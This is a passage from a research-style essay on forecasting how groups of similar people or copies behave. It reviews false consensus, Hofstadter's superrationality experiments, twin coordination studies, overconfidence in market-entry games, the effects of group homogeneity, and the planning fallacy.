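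All but one of the groups that received the number directly showed the opposite of a false consensus effect. Every group that had to work it out showed the effect. The reward was the same in both conditions, so money alone doesn't remove the bias. But Krueger and Clement had also stated the other people's choices plainly, and their students still favored their own. They used imaginary encounters in one experiment and a single stranger in the other, with no prize for accuracy. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

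### Projection when choices interact

In games, people's beliefs about others can match their own choices even when they aren't projecting. A player who wants to cooperate only if her partner does, for example, has good reason to cooperate when she expects cooperation. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, designed a game in which a player's interests favor choosing differently from how she expects her partner to choose.

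Each player picks A or B. Picking A pays 30 whatever the opponent does. Picking B pays 70 if the opponent picks A and nothing if the opponent also picks B. If p is the chance that the opponent picks A, then B pays 70p on average, which exceeds 30 when p is above about 43%. Players who care about their own earnings should therefore pick B when they expect A. If people formed beliefs only to justify their choices, those who picked B would expect more A's than those who picked A.

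Rubinstein and Salant found the reverse. Their participants were current and former students, almost all of whom had taken a course in game theory. Before playing, they ranked the four possible outcomes, and 74% gave rankings that put their own earnings first. Among those in this group who chose before stating their beliefs, participants who picked A thought 60.4% of players would pick A, while those who picked B thought 46.3% would. When participants stated their beliefs first, the gap shrank from 14 points to 8. In a trust game, by contrast, Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt found no evidence that the order mattered.

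These results show that people project in games, but not that they project too much. Rubinstein and Salant's argument depends on a player's beliefs being unrelated to her attitude to risk. But a cautious player might pick A for the guaranteed 30 and, treating herself as Dawes's sample of one, reasonably take her caution as a sign that other people are cautious too.

The game also resembles a splitting problem, since the two players earn the most in total when they choose differently. Anyone certain that she was playing an exact copy, who would always choose as she did, would avoid B, because two players who pick B earn nothing. The people who picked B thought, on average, that there was a 54% chance their opponent would pick it too, which made B worth about 32, barely more than the safe 30.

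### From strangers to copies

Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) point out that projection is rational when a person's own type is informative about someone else's. The right amount of projection therefore depends on how much the two people have in common.

Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* models this dependence exactly. Suppose a population leans one of two ways, each equally likely, and every member independently follows the lean with probability p. A member who knows only her own choice should expect another member to make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The same sum gives the matching rate for two copies, so it ranges from 50%, where she can infer nothing about anyone else from her choice, to 100%, for copies that always make the same choice. Strangers with little in common are near the bottom of this range.

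A language model whose output varies from run to run falls between the two. One run is only one draw from the probabilities that its copies share. If a researcher starts with no idea how often the model will output yes, a single yes should raise the probability she assigns to a yes from the next copy to 2/3, just as it did for the student with the sandwich board. Twenty yeses in a row should raise it to 21/22, or about 95%.

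The researcher's own choice doesn't belong in that sample, because she is not a copy of the model. Her choice could still be informative if people and models tended to choose alike, but she would need evidence that they do. Without it, her choice could mislead her. Hoch also asked business students to predict the answers in his consumer survey. The students' own answers tended to be the opposite of the consumers', so projecting more would have made their predictions worse.

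None of these experiments asked people to predict a language model, so we don't know how strongly people project onto one. Krueger and Clement mention earlier work in which students projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto groups they didn't belong to. A researcher who sees a model as alien might therefore be less likely to project too much onto it than one who thinks of it as a colleague.

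## Games between similar minds: Hofstadter's friends, identical twins and an earlier self

The more the people in a group resemble a forecaster, the more her own choice reveals about theirs. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his Scientific American columns, Douglas Hofstadter argued that this should also affect what she chooses. He thought that if everyone in a group reasons equally well, they should cooperate even where standard game theory implies that none of them should. He tried this out on twenty friends in 1983.

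### One letter, twenty friends

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has decided. Hofstadter used these payoffs:

| Your choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You get $3 | You get $0 |
| Defect | You get $5 | You get $1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but if both players defect, they get $1 each instead of the $3 each they would get by cooperating. In a one-shot game the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

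Each friend sent in a single choice, which was played against each of the other nineteen. Hofstadter's letter bore his request that they earn as much as they could for themselves and consult nobody. If k of the other nineteen cooperate, a cooperator earns 3k dollars and a defector earns 5k + (19 − k), or 4k + 19. Defecting therefore always earns at least $19 more. But each friend earns $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.

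Hofstadter compared the problem to arithmetic. Two children in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the letter's question also has only one rational answer, twenty equally rational people will all find it, so either all twenty cooperate or all twenty defect. Each person gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called people who reason this way superrational. They are rational, and they assume that the others are rational and make the same assumption about everyone else.

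The argument doesn't require one person's choice to affect another's, so it applies even if the other nineteen answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 doesn't change what the other children wrote, but she now expects that they wrote 39 too. Hofstadter thought a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should change her expectations in the same way.

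He also considered whether superrational players should leave the choice to chance. If both players in a pair cooperate with probability p, each earns on average

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This rises steadily from $1 when p is 0 to $3 when p is 1, so they do best by cooperating for certain.

Hofstadter expected most of his friends to cooperate, but six cooperated and fourteen defected. Each cooperator earned $15 and each defector $43. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. He had also expected Dorothy Denning to cooperate and her husband Peter to defect, but they did the opposite.

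Six cooperators out of twenty is not unusually low. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites one-shot experiments in which 37% of people cooperated in a laboratory and 47% online. A sample of twenty is too small to distinguish 30% from 37%, but there is no sign that Hofstadter's friends cooperated more than strangers do.

One friend, Scott Buresh, got the forecast almost exactly right by simulating himself. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defecting would pay more against that many, and defected. His forecast succeeded because he projected his wavering rather than his final decision, which would have led him to predict twenty defectors. This is only one case, and it may have been luck.

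### Equally bright is not the same as identical

The result counts against Hofstadter's forecast because he expected his friends, whom he considered about equally bright, to follow the same line of thought, and they followed several. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and defected because nothing he did could affect the others. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, which came up for cooperation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be cheated than cheat, and Charles Brenner because he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that his friends were cooperating for the wrong reasons. This also explains why he couldn't predict their choices, since even those who chose as he hoped weren't thinking as he did.

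Unlike Hofstadter's friends, twenty deterministic copies who read the same letter in the same circumstances must all choose alike, so $57 and $19 really are the only possible outcomes. The experiment doesn't refute the argument for exact copies, because no two of the friends were copies. However, a forecaster who knows that copies will agree still doesn't know what they will choose. Twenty Dennetts who decided as he did would earn $57 each, and twenty Nagels would earn $19 each. Twenty Morgans, each tossing a separate coin, would average $42.75 each. Any of them might decide differently if they learned that the other players were copies.

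The argument works only if the two players are similar enough. If you expect the other player to match your choice with probability r, whichever choice you make, cooperating earns 3r on average and defecting earns r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating is therefore better only if r is above 5/7, about 71%. Dawes treated a person's own choice as a sample of one, which implies that someone with no other information should expect the next person to agree with her two times in three. This is slightly below 71%, so a player who accepted Hofstadter's reasoning but knew nothing about the others would still earn more, on average, by defecting.

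Many decision theorists would reject this calculation. Like Nagel, they think a choice should depend only on what it causes, and defecting earns you more whatever the others have already done. They would say the same about a game against exact copies. A forecaster needs to know which side of this dispute the copied person is on, but doesn't need to settle it. Copies of someone who agrees with Nagel will all defect, and each will earn less than if they had all cooperated.

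### A million dollars divided by a googolplex

Hofstadter ended the same column by announcing a lottery open to anyone. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on a postcard, so a larger number raised a reader's chance of winning but reduced the prize.

More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 were for a single entry, 33 for a million, 9 for a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) and 14 for a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros). Some readers defined numbers so enormous that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest, so he never found out who had won, and the prize was effectively zero.

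Superrational readers would have rolled dice to decide whether to enter. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each had rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and sent in one entry only if a particular side came up, the prize would have averaged nearly $520,000, even allowing for a 22% chance that nobody entered. By this standard, the readers who sent in one entry without rolling weren't cooperating either, since 2,000 such entries would have reduced the prize to $500.

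Hofstadter had been confident that the magazine's money was safe, and this time he was right. He predicted a crowd of strangers better than he had predicted his friends, much as Epley and Dunning's participants predicted other people better than themselves. The readers, by contrast, seem to have projected too little of their own thinking onto others. Hofstadter suspected that nearly everyone who wrote a number above a million thought nobody else would, yet fourteen people wrote a googolplex. Some may simply have enjoyed naming a huge number, since entering cost only a stamp.

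The dice are necessary because the lottery is partly a splitting problem. The column also describes a purer case, in which a rich eccentric offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people, provided that exactly one of them sends a telegram. If twenty copies all make the same choice, they get nothing. If they can't communicate and each sends a telegram with the same probability, the best probability is 1/20. The chance that exactly one sends a telegram is then 20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, so they lose the money more often than not even when they all use the best strategy.

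Doubt can also spread among similar people without any communication. In a game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that everyone should hold back, but Wolf said he would press.

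If each of the others holds back with probability q, holding back earns $1,000 × q¹⁹ on average, which beats $100 only when q is above about 89%. Someone who thinks she would press one time in ten, and that the others are like her, should hold back. If she thinks she would press one time in eight, she should press, and so should everyone like her. A person could thus be reliable enough to work alone but too unreliable to work with nineteen copies of herself. Hofstadter called the doubt that leads people to press "reverberant doubt" and thought quicker minds would fall into it sooner, though he had no experiment to show it.

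### Identical twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to human copies that researchers can study. They have nearly the same genes but separate memories, and most know each other very well. Researchers usually compare them with fraternal twins, who also grow up together but are no more closely related than other siblings.

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. The identical twins cooperated on more trials than the fraternal twins, and the type of twin was also related to how steadily a pair kept cooperating.

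Hofstadter would have wanted this result, but superrationality may have had nothing to do with it. The twins played repeatedly, so they could respond to each other's earlier choices. They also cared about each other. Segal, Hershberger and Arad (2003), in *Meeting one's twin*, found that even among twins raised apart and later reunited, identical twins felt closer to each other than fraternal twins did.

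Affection could produce cooperation without any similarity in reasoning. With Hofstadter's payoffs, suppose a player values each dollar her twin receives as much as w dollars of her own. If her twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5. If her twin defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. If w is above 2/3, she does better by cooperating in both cases, even if she has no idea how her twin thinks.

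Matching problems are a cleaner test because both people want to give the same answer, so they don't need affection for each other to cooperate. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins" (unrelated siblings of the same age), all aged 7 to 13. The children answered some questions individually and others while trying to coordinate with their twin. Identical twins agreed more than either other group, so growing up in the same home can't be the whole explanation.

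McGuire, Marelich and colleagues (2014), in *Meeting of minds*, found the same advantage in 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59. Both kinds of twins matched more often when they tried to. Niculae, Segal and Marelich (2020), in *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination*, replicated both findings with requests such as naming a book. Segal took part in most of this research, so confirmation from other groups would be useful, but the results are consistent.

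Similarity was less helpful when twins wanted the same thing and only one could have it. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of Singaporean children a game in which they pulled for marbles. As the researchers had predicted, the fraternal twins competed more when the twins had to take turns winning. But the identical twins competed much more when every success rewarded both twins, fighting over which end of the apparatus to use.

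Loh and Elliott suggest that neither identical twin was reliably dominant. If so, the twins faced a splitting problem, with no difference between them to determine who goes where. The sample was small and the result was unexpected, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Working together can also change how well each twin performs. Segal and colleagues describe a 1934 experiment in which some identical twins differed clearly in skill when they worked apart, but when they worked together, the more skillful twin let the other catch up. A forecast that added up what each could do alone would have been too high. In Segal's own studies, however, identical twins completed a puzzle together more successfully than fraternal twins, although all the children were competent on their own.

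### Friends who tried to predict each other

Friends know each other better than strangers do, which ought to help in a matching problem. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) tested this in *Testing team reasoning*. They invited 220 people to a laboratory in pairs of friends and had some play with their friend and others with a stranger. The players saw twenty sets of cards marked with points. If both chose the same card, they both won its points, and otherwise neither won anything. The computer shuffled the cards separately for each player, so they couldn't match by both choosing the leftmost card.

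One set had five cards worth 10 and one worth 9. Two players who each pick a ten match only one time in five, for an average of 2 points. If both pick the nine, they are certain to win 9. A player who asks which card she would like to win picks a ten. She would pick the nine if she asked what the two of them should do, an approach economists call team reasoning.

When the researchers grouped the players by their choices, 46.4% of the strangers fell into the team-reasoning group, compared with 20.6% of the friends. Most of the friends, 58.8%, kept picking the highest cards. Friends did no better than strangers, matching on an average of 4.63 of the twenty sets compared with 5.24, a difference small enough to be chance.

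The friends seem to have been trying to predict each other. Every player rated how much they had thought about matching, as opposed to winning more points, and guessed how much their partner had. The guesses correlated more strongly with the players' own ratings among friends (0.63) than among strangers (0.34), but showed no sign of accuracy in either group. People apparently projected their own thinking onto friends more than onto strangers, without having better reason to.

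Even accurate projection wouldn't have been enough. Among players who said they always picked the highest card, 88.7% expected their partner to do the same. Two such players could be right about each other and still fail to match four times out of five when faced with the five tens. Two exact copies would fail just as often, because they would see the tens in a different order and have no other way to tell the cards apart.

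The gap between 46.4% and 20.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. Thom and colleagues had predicted more team reasoning among friends, and they ran the grouping after that prediction failed. Overall, friends picked the team-reasoning card only slightly more often than strangers, an average of 10.04 times compared with 9.63. They had also run an online experiment with 632 students, in which they told some players that their partner shared their nationality and political preference. Those players thought their partners were more like them, but they were no more likely to pick the team-reasoning card.

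### The same player, five years earlier

Nobody can play against a copy of themselves, but people who keep records of their games can check whether they would make the same moves again. In 2020, an Othello player went back to twenty of their own games from September 2015, hid the moves that came next, and chose a move in each of 144 positions. The choice matched the 2015 move in 57% of the positions, and in 76% the player still found the 2015 move at least plausible. The player's correction for chance implies that random legal moves would have matched about 16% of the time.

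The player didn't think their game had improved since 2015, so learning probably explains little of the difference. The idea came from a chess player who had tried the same thing with online games from the previous month, leaving out positions where the best move was obvious. The chess player expected to repeat about 80% of the moves but repeated 10 out of 25, and hadn't thought of some of the old moves at all this time. The chess player attributed most of this to circumstances, such as the time of day and not being in a real game.

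If two selves start from the same position and agree on each move 57% of the time, they have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.57²) of differing at least once in their first two moves, which puts them in different games.

One person's results can disprove a claim about that person. The chess player was wrong to expect 80%, and the Othello player knows their rate of agreement to within about eight percentage points, if the positions are independent. But 144 positions from one player are almost no evidence of how consistent other people are, or of whether this player would be equally consistent in answering Hofstadter's letter.

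The Othello test also lacks a comparison with other players. If another player of the same strength had matched 55% of the old moves, the 57% would mostly reflect what good players do in those positions. Two copies made this morning would presumably agree more often than two selves five years apart, but neither experiment shows by how much. A forecaster who expects thirty copies of herself to choose alike could at least write down her answers to a set of working decisions, then answer the same questions a week later without looking at her first answers.

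## Overconfidence in market-entry games and in groups of similar people

Someone who knows what thirty copies of herself would choose to do may still misjudge how well they would do it. Psychologists call many such misjudgments overconfidence, a term that covers three different errors. A person can make one of these errors while making the opposite of another.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. A student who got three answers right on a ten-question quiz and believes she got five has overestimated her performance. If she believes she came top of a class in which half the students beat her, she has ranked herself too high, which is called overplacement. The third kind, overprecision, is being too certain. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a range that a person is 90% sure contains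 some number, such as the length of the Nile. According to Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, such ranges contain the correct number as little as half the time.

Moore and Healy measured all three errors at once. They gave 82 students eighteen short quizzes of varying difficulty. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for accurate estimates.

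| Quiz | Average score out of 10 | Estimate of own score | Error about own score | Error about own lead over the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students thought they had scored about twice as much as they had, yet they expected the other person to have scored even higher, about 2.9 points. They therefore overestimated their own scores but ranked themselves too low. In another study that Moore and Healy cite, people put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the plants of the Amazon at just 6% on average, although the true average has to be 50%, ignoring ties.

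Moore and Healy can explain this pattern without assuming that anyone is vain or modest. Suppose a student expects to score 5 and scores 9. Either the quiz was easy or she is unusually good at it, and she can't tell which. Her best guess about the others lies somewhere between the two numbers:

expected score of others = β × 5 + (1 − β) × 9

Here β is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between quizzes. If β is one half, a person who scores 9 guesses that the others scored 7. If everyone scored 9, they all believe they beat the others by two points. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, they all guess that the others scored 3 and believe they did worse than average.

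If the other person is an exact copy of the student, the two don't differ, so β is zero and she should expect the copy to have scored 9 as well. A student who believes the other person is an exact copy will therefore not rank herself above or below the copy, but she can still overestimate them both.

On hard quizzes, Moore and Healy's students overestimated other people's scores more than their own. A forecaster with the same habit would be too optimistic about thirty copies of herself working on a hard project, and even more so about thirty strangers. This also qualifies the suggestion, drawn from Epley and Dunning's studies, that a forecaster does better to imagine thirty strangers than thirty copies.

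The students made those estimates after taking the quiz, whereas someone simulating a team usually has to guess in advance. Moore and Healy also asked for guesses before the quiz. On average, the students expected both themselves and the other person to score 5.36 points, close to the actual average of 5.16. But they were far too sure of these guesses. The ranges they gave before the quiz should have contained the score about 90% of the time but did so only 55% of the time, compared with 86% for ranges given afterwards.

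The students' estimates of their own scores showed no steady improvement over eighteen rounds, even though they saw the correct answers and both scores after every round. It also isn't safe to correct a forecast by assuming that the forecaster is generally overconfident, because Li (2024) found that people who overestimate or overplace themselves on one task don't reliably do so on another, though overprecision may be more stable.

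### Entering a market against people like yourself

People who misjudge how they rank against their competitors can lose money. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether new businesses fail partly because their founders overrate their skill. They had groups of about a dozen or more players decide in each round whether to enter a market.

At the start of each round, the players learned how many entrants the market had room for: two, four, six or eight. They then decided at the same time, each starting with $10. Those who stayed out kept it. The best-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks. With room for four, for example, they won $20, $15, $10 and $5. Every other entrant lost $10. If E players entered a market with room for c, and E was at least c, their total profit in dollars was

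50 − 10(E − c)

The entrants therefore made money as a group until five more entered than the market could hold.

In twelve rounds, chance determined the ranks. In the other twelve, the ranks depended on the players' scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz, which they took after making all their decisions. The same people played both kinds of round, so a general taste for gambling would have affected both. For half of the sessions, Camerer and Lovallo also told potential recruits that their skill would affect their earnings.

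| Players | How ranks were set | Average total profit per round | Entrants beyond capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | Chance | $19.79 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary recruits | Skill | $10.83 | 3.9 |
| Volunteers who knew skill mattered | Chance | $13.96 | 3.6 |
| Volunteers who knew skill mattered | Skill | −$13.13 | 6.3 |

The last column follows from the payoff rule, assuming enough players entered to fill the market each round. When players were ranked by skill, about one more entered per round among ordinary recruits and nearly three more among the volunteers, who lost money as a group.

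Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the main cause of excess entry was overconfidence, rather than a failure to foresee how crowded the market would be. They had every player forecast the number of entrants and worked out what each forecast implied for the average entrant's profit. Players entered even when their own forecasts implied that the average entrant would do poorly, presumably because they expected to be better than average.

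Camerer and Lovallo called the volunteers' mistake reference group neglect, which means failing to allow for rivals having selected themselves for the same reason you did. Imagine a sports fan who correctly believes she knows more trivia than 80% of students. If only the top 40% of students volunteer, she is exactly in the middle of the group she will play against. Her mistake is to compare herself with students in general instead of with the other volunteers.

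The error concerns people like oneself and is nearly the reverse of false consensus. A participant reasoned "I'm good at this, so I'll sign up" but didn't attribute the same thought to the others who signed up. The readers who sent Hofstadter a googolplex of lottery entries seem to have made a similar mistake.

Exact copies are an extreme case, because whatever makes one of them confident makes all of them confident. If fourteen identical players all enter a market with room for four, they lose $50 in total, and if they all stay out, they leave $50 unclaimed. Similarly, a programmer might expect to lead a team because she is its best designer, but in a team of her copies, everyone is equally good at design and has the same reason to expect to lead.

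### Two attempts to repeat the result

The experiment has had more influence than its size justifies. It had eight sessions, only four of them with volunteers, and six of the eight included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated it with equal numbers of men and women, first with 118 people in New Zealand and then with 112 in the Czech Republic.

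Neither experiment reproduced the main findings. In New Zealand, an average of 5.75 players entered when chance set the ranks and 6.26 when skill did. The Czech averages were 7.20 and 7.53. Total profits were slightly lower in the skill rounds, as in the original, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Volunteers didn't reliably lose more from skill ranking than ordinary recruits did. In the Czech experiment, ranking by skill reduced profits by about 6 korunas per round for volunteers and 50 for ordinary recruits, in a game where a failed entrant lost 100.

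Some of the New Zealand players even seem to have taken their rivals' skill into account. Women who had volunteered for a session based on sports and current-events trivia entered in 27% of their decisions, compared with 43% for women who hadn't been told about the trivia. The women who volunteered scored lower on the quiz than the men who volunteered, so it made sense for them to enter less often.

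These may not have been fair tests of reference group neglect, because that neglect can only cost players money if the volunteers are stronger than ordinary recruits, and Danková and Servátka found that theirs scored no better. Camerer and Lovallo didn't report their players' scores, so we can't tell from their paper whether their volunteers were stronger. The replications are better evidence against the broader claim that people enter too often whenever skill decides the outcome.

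Difficulty probably matters too. Collins's *Overconfidence* summarizes later experiments by Moore and colleagues in which too few players entered markets that looked difficult, because people ranked themselves too low. Someone predicting how a society of their copies would behave therefore can't assume that every copy will want to lead, since they might all wait for somebody better qualified if the task looks hard.

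### A murder case and a newcomer

Market-entry games show how people judge themselves against rivals. A separate question is whether similar people who work together overrate their group. *The Pain is Worth the Gain* (2009), by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale, is the best-known experiment on this question.

The participants in the study described in Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the 'socially distinct' outsider* (2009) belonged to fraternities and sororities, the residential clubs at American universities. Three members of the same house began discussing a murder case, and a fourth person joined them after about five minutes. The newcomer came from either their own house or a rival one, and agreed with none, one or two of the original members about who had committed the murder. The group then named a suspect, and each member rated the discussion and their confidence in the answer.

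Groups with an outsider solved the case more often than groups with an insider. Harvard Business Review's *Diverse Teams Feel Less Comfortable* gives success rates of 60% and 29%, excluding groups whose original members already knew the answer. The economist Tim Harford, cited by the event planners' association PCMA, gives 75% and 54% for what appears to be the same experiment, a difference of 21 percentage points instead of 31. His figures probably include every group.

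| Newcomer | Correct, leaving out groups that already knew | Correct, Harford's figures | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same house | 29% | 54% | Higher, whether the group was right or wrong |
| From a rival house | 60% | 75% | Lower overall, but higher in groups that were right |

The groups with an insider also thought they had worked together more effectively. *Rethinking the Baseline in Diversity Research*, by Apfelbaum, Phillips and Richeson, describes a later analysis of which groups were confident and when. Among similar people, confidence revealed little about whether the group had the right answer, which is perhaps the most relevant finding for a forecaster. The original article didn't report this relationship, so the finding deserves less weight than the difference in accuracy until someone sets out to test it.

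Phillips and her colleagues attribute the improvement to the original members' discomfort, not to new ideas from the outsiders. A member who agreed with an outsider against his friends wanted to show that he had good reasons, and the others worked harder to settle the disagreement. A 2003 version of *The Pain is Worth the Gain* reported that members who sided with an insider instead felt validated but performed worse than members who didn't.

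A person who imagines working with copies of herself can easily picture them all agreeing and getting along. If she takes this as a sign that the work would go well, she is making the same mistake as the groups with an insider. She would do better to ask what a copy would notice that she had missed.

However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about copies. Members of a fraternity share friendships and loyalties, but may think about a murder case quite differently. Copies would also share ways of thinking, and therefore blind spots. Nobody knows whether a person would be as reluctant to contradict a copy as a friend, and AI agents might feel no such reluctance. The study is better evidence about the person making the forecast than about how a team of agents would behave.

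### Do similar groups distort people's judgment?

Apfelbaum and his colleagues argue that similarity has effects of its own, and that researchers shouldn't treat a group of similar people as neutral. They found that in 205 of 240 articles on diverse groups, researchers attributed their main result to diversity alone. Most researchers would likewise describe the murder experiment as a study of what diversity does.

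To test this, they told White participants that they were joining a three-person online trivia team. Some saw that both teammates were also White, and others saw that one was Black and one was Asian. Two other groups learned nothing about their teammates' race. All three members contributed equally to the team's score, so anyone who claimed more or less than a third of the responsibility was wrong.

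People with White teammates took more credit for good results, and blamed their teammates more for bad ones, than people on the mixed team did. Comparisons with the two other groups suggested that the similar team was the unusual one. If this extended to copies, a person might credit herself with most of her team's success even though her teammates were exactly as capable as she was. But Apfelbaum and colleagues call the result preliminary, and people who share a race may have little else in common.

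Two other experiments suggest that groups of similar people apply less scrutiny. Samuel Sommers showed a trial of a Black defendant to 29 mock juries, 14 of them all White. The all-White juries made more factual errors and considered a narrower range of information than the mixed ones, although The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006) reports that both kinds reached similar verdicts. The defendant's race may have made jurors in mixed groups unusually careful. The Duke Chronicle's *Racial diversity makes individuals less likely to conform, study finds* (2017) describes an experiment by Sarah Gaither and Evan Apfelbaum in which White participants went along with bad decisions more often in all-White groups than in mixed ones.

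### When similar groups do better

These findings don't show that adding different people dependably improves a team. Apfelbaum and his colleagues acknowledge that more than fifty years of research has produced few consistent findings about diversity and performance. In matching problems, similarity itself helps, as the studies of identical twins showed.

Diverse teams can also fail to use their differences. The organizational psychologist Leslie DeChurch and her colleagues found that members of these teams tend to seek out people who are like them in some way and talk about what they have in common. In UCF's *Share and Share Alike*, DeChurch says this makes them even less likely than teams of similar people to discuss the differences that should help them. An outsider's knowledge can improve the group's answer only if the outsider mentions it.

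Another murder-mystery experiment suggests that the best team depends on how information is distributed. *Group Composition and Decision Making* compared groups of three acquaintances, two acquaintances and a stranger, and three strangers. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had read all the clues, but groups containing acquaintances did best when each person held clues the others hadn't seen. Perhaps acquaintances exchange what they know more easily, while strangers are more willing to challenge a conclusion that everyone has drawn from the same evidence.

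Familiarity and similarity are different, but copies would have both. At the start of a project, thirty copies have all read the same clues, as in the situation where the strangers did better. After a few hours on different modules, each copy knows things the others don't, and understanding one another quickly could then help more than a fresh opinion.

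## Late theses and LEGO teams: forecasting time and labour

The question about thirty copies starts from a job that takes one person a month. That month is itself a forecast, and people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect your own project to go to plan even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Forecasters also underestimate how much extra labour a larger team needs.

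### A textbook that took eight years

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. He tells the story in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, an excerpt from one of his books. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and two chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

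Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had needed from the same point. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but the ministry never used the book.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the team's way of forecasting the inside view. The members extrapolated from their own plan and the time the first two chapters had taken. The outside view starts from how similar past cases turned out and adjusts for what is unusual about the present one. Fox had the information he needed for an outside view, but until Kahneman asked, he had not connected it with his own forecast, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

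The inside view failed partly because the early chapters were easier than the later ones. It also left out the divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials that delayed the work, because nobody could have predicted any particular one. If a project faces twenty independent setbacks, each with a 5% chance of happening, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A forecaster who dismisses each setback as unlikely will therefore often predict too early a date, even though most of the setbacks never happen.

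Kahneman warns that Fox's figures came so close by luck, and that one project can't prove the outside view works. He argues for it more generally, on the grounds that well-chosen past cases at least indicate roughly what to expect, while the inside view may be far off.

### Theses later than the worst case

Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would submit their honours theses (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994). Each student gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible.

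| Forecast | Average predicted days | Average actual days | Students who finished by the date they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

More than half of the students finished later than their own worst-case estimate, or not at all. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so they understate the delay. The forecasts were still a good guide to which students would finish first. Students who named later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between their best estimates and their actual completion times.

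Imagining the worst made the forecasts later but no more accurate. The worst-case dates were off by 23.2 days on average and the best estimates by 22.6. Nearly all the best estimates were too early, while the worst-case dates were more evenly split between too early and too late.

The students may have been trying to make a good impression, so Buehler and colleagues told some participants in another study that they would check the accuracy of their predictions. Those participants were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students expected to finish an academic task in 5.8 days but took 10.7. They were 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but met only 37% of them.

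The researchers recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about problems that might come up. When asked, most of the students could remember missing an earlier target, but they attributed their own lateness to more temporary and specific causes than they did a friend's.

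Remembering the past wasn't enough to correct the forecasts. In a further study, 123 students had a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Some first described how close to the deadline they usually finished, and were then about as optimistic as students who hadn't. Others did this and also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, then wrote a plausible story in which that happened. This group's average prediction and average finishing time were both 7.0 days. But individual predictions were still off by 1.9 days on average, about as much as everyone else's, because some students had become too pessimistic.

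### Forecasting someone else's work

Colleagues often expect a project to run late when the person doing it doesn't. Buehler et al. tested this by asking 123 observers to predict when particular students would finish the computer assignment. Each observer saw the student's own prediction, together with the student's plans, past record or both.

The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5, so they overestimated by slightly more than the students underestimated. The observers' average miss was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students, though that difference could be due to chance.

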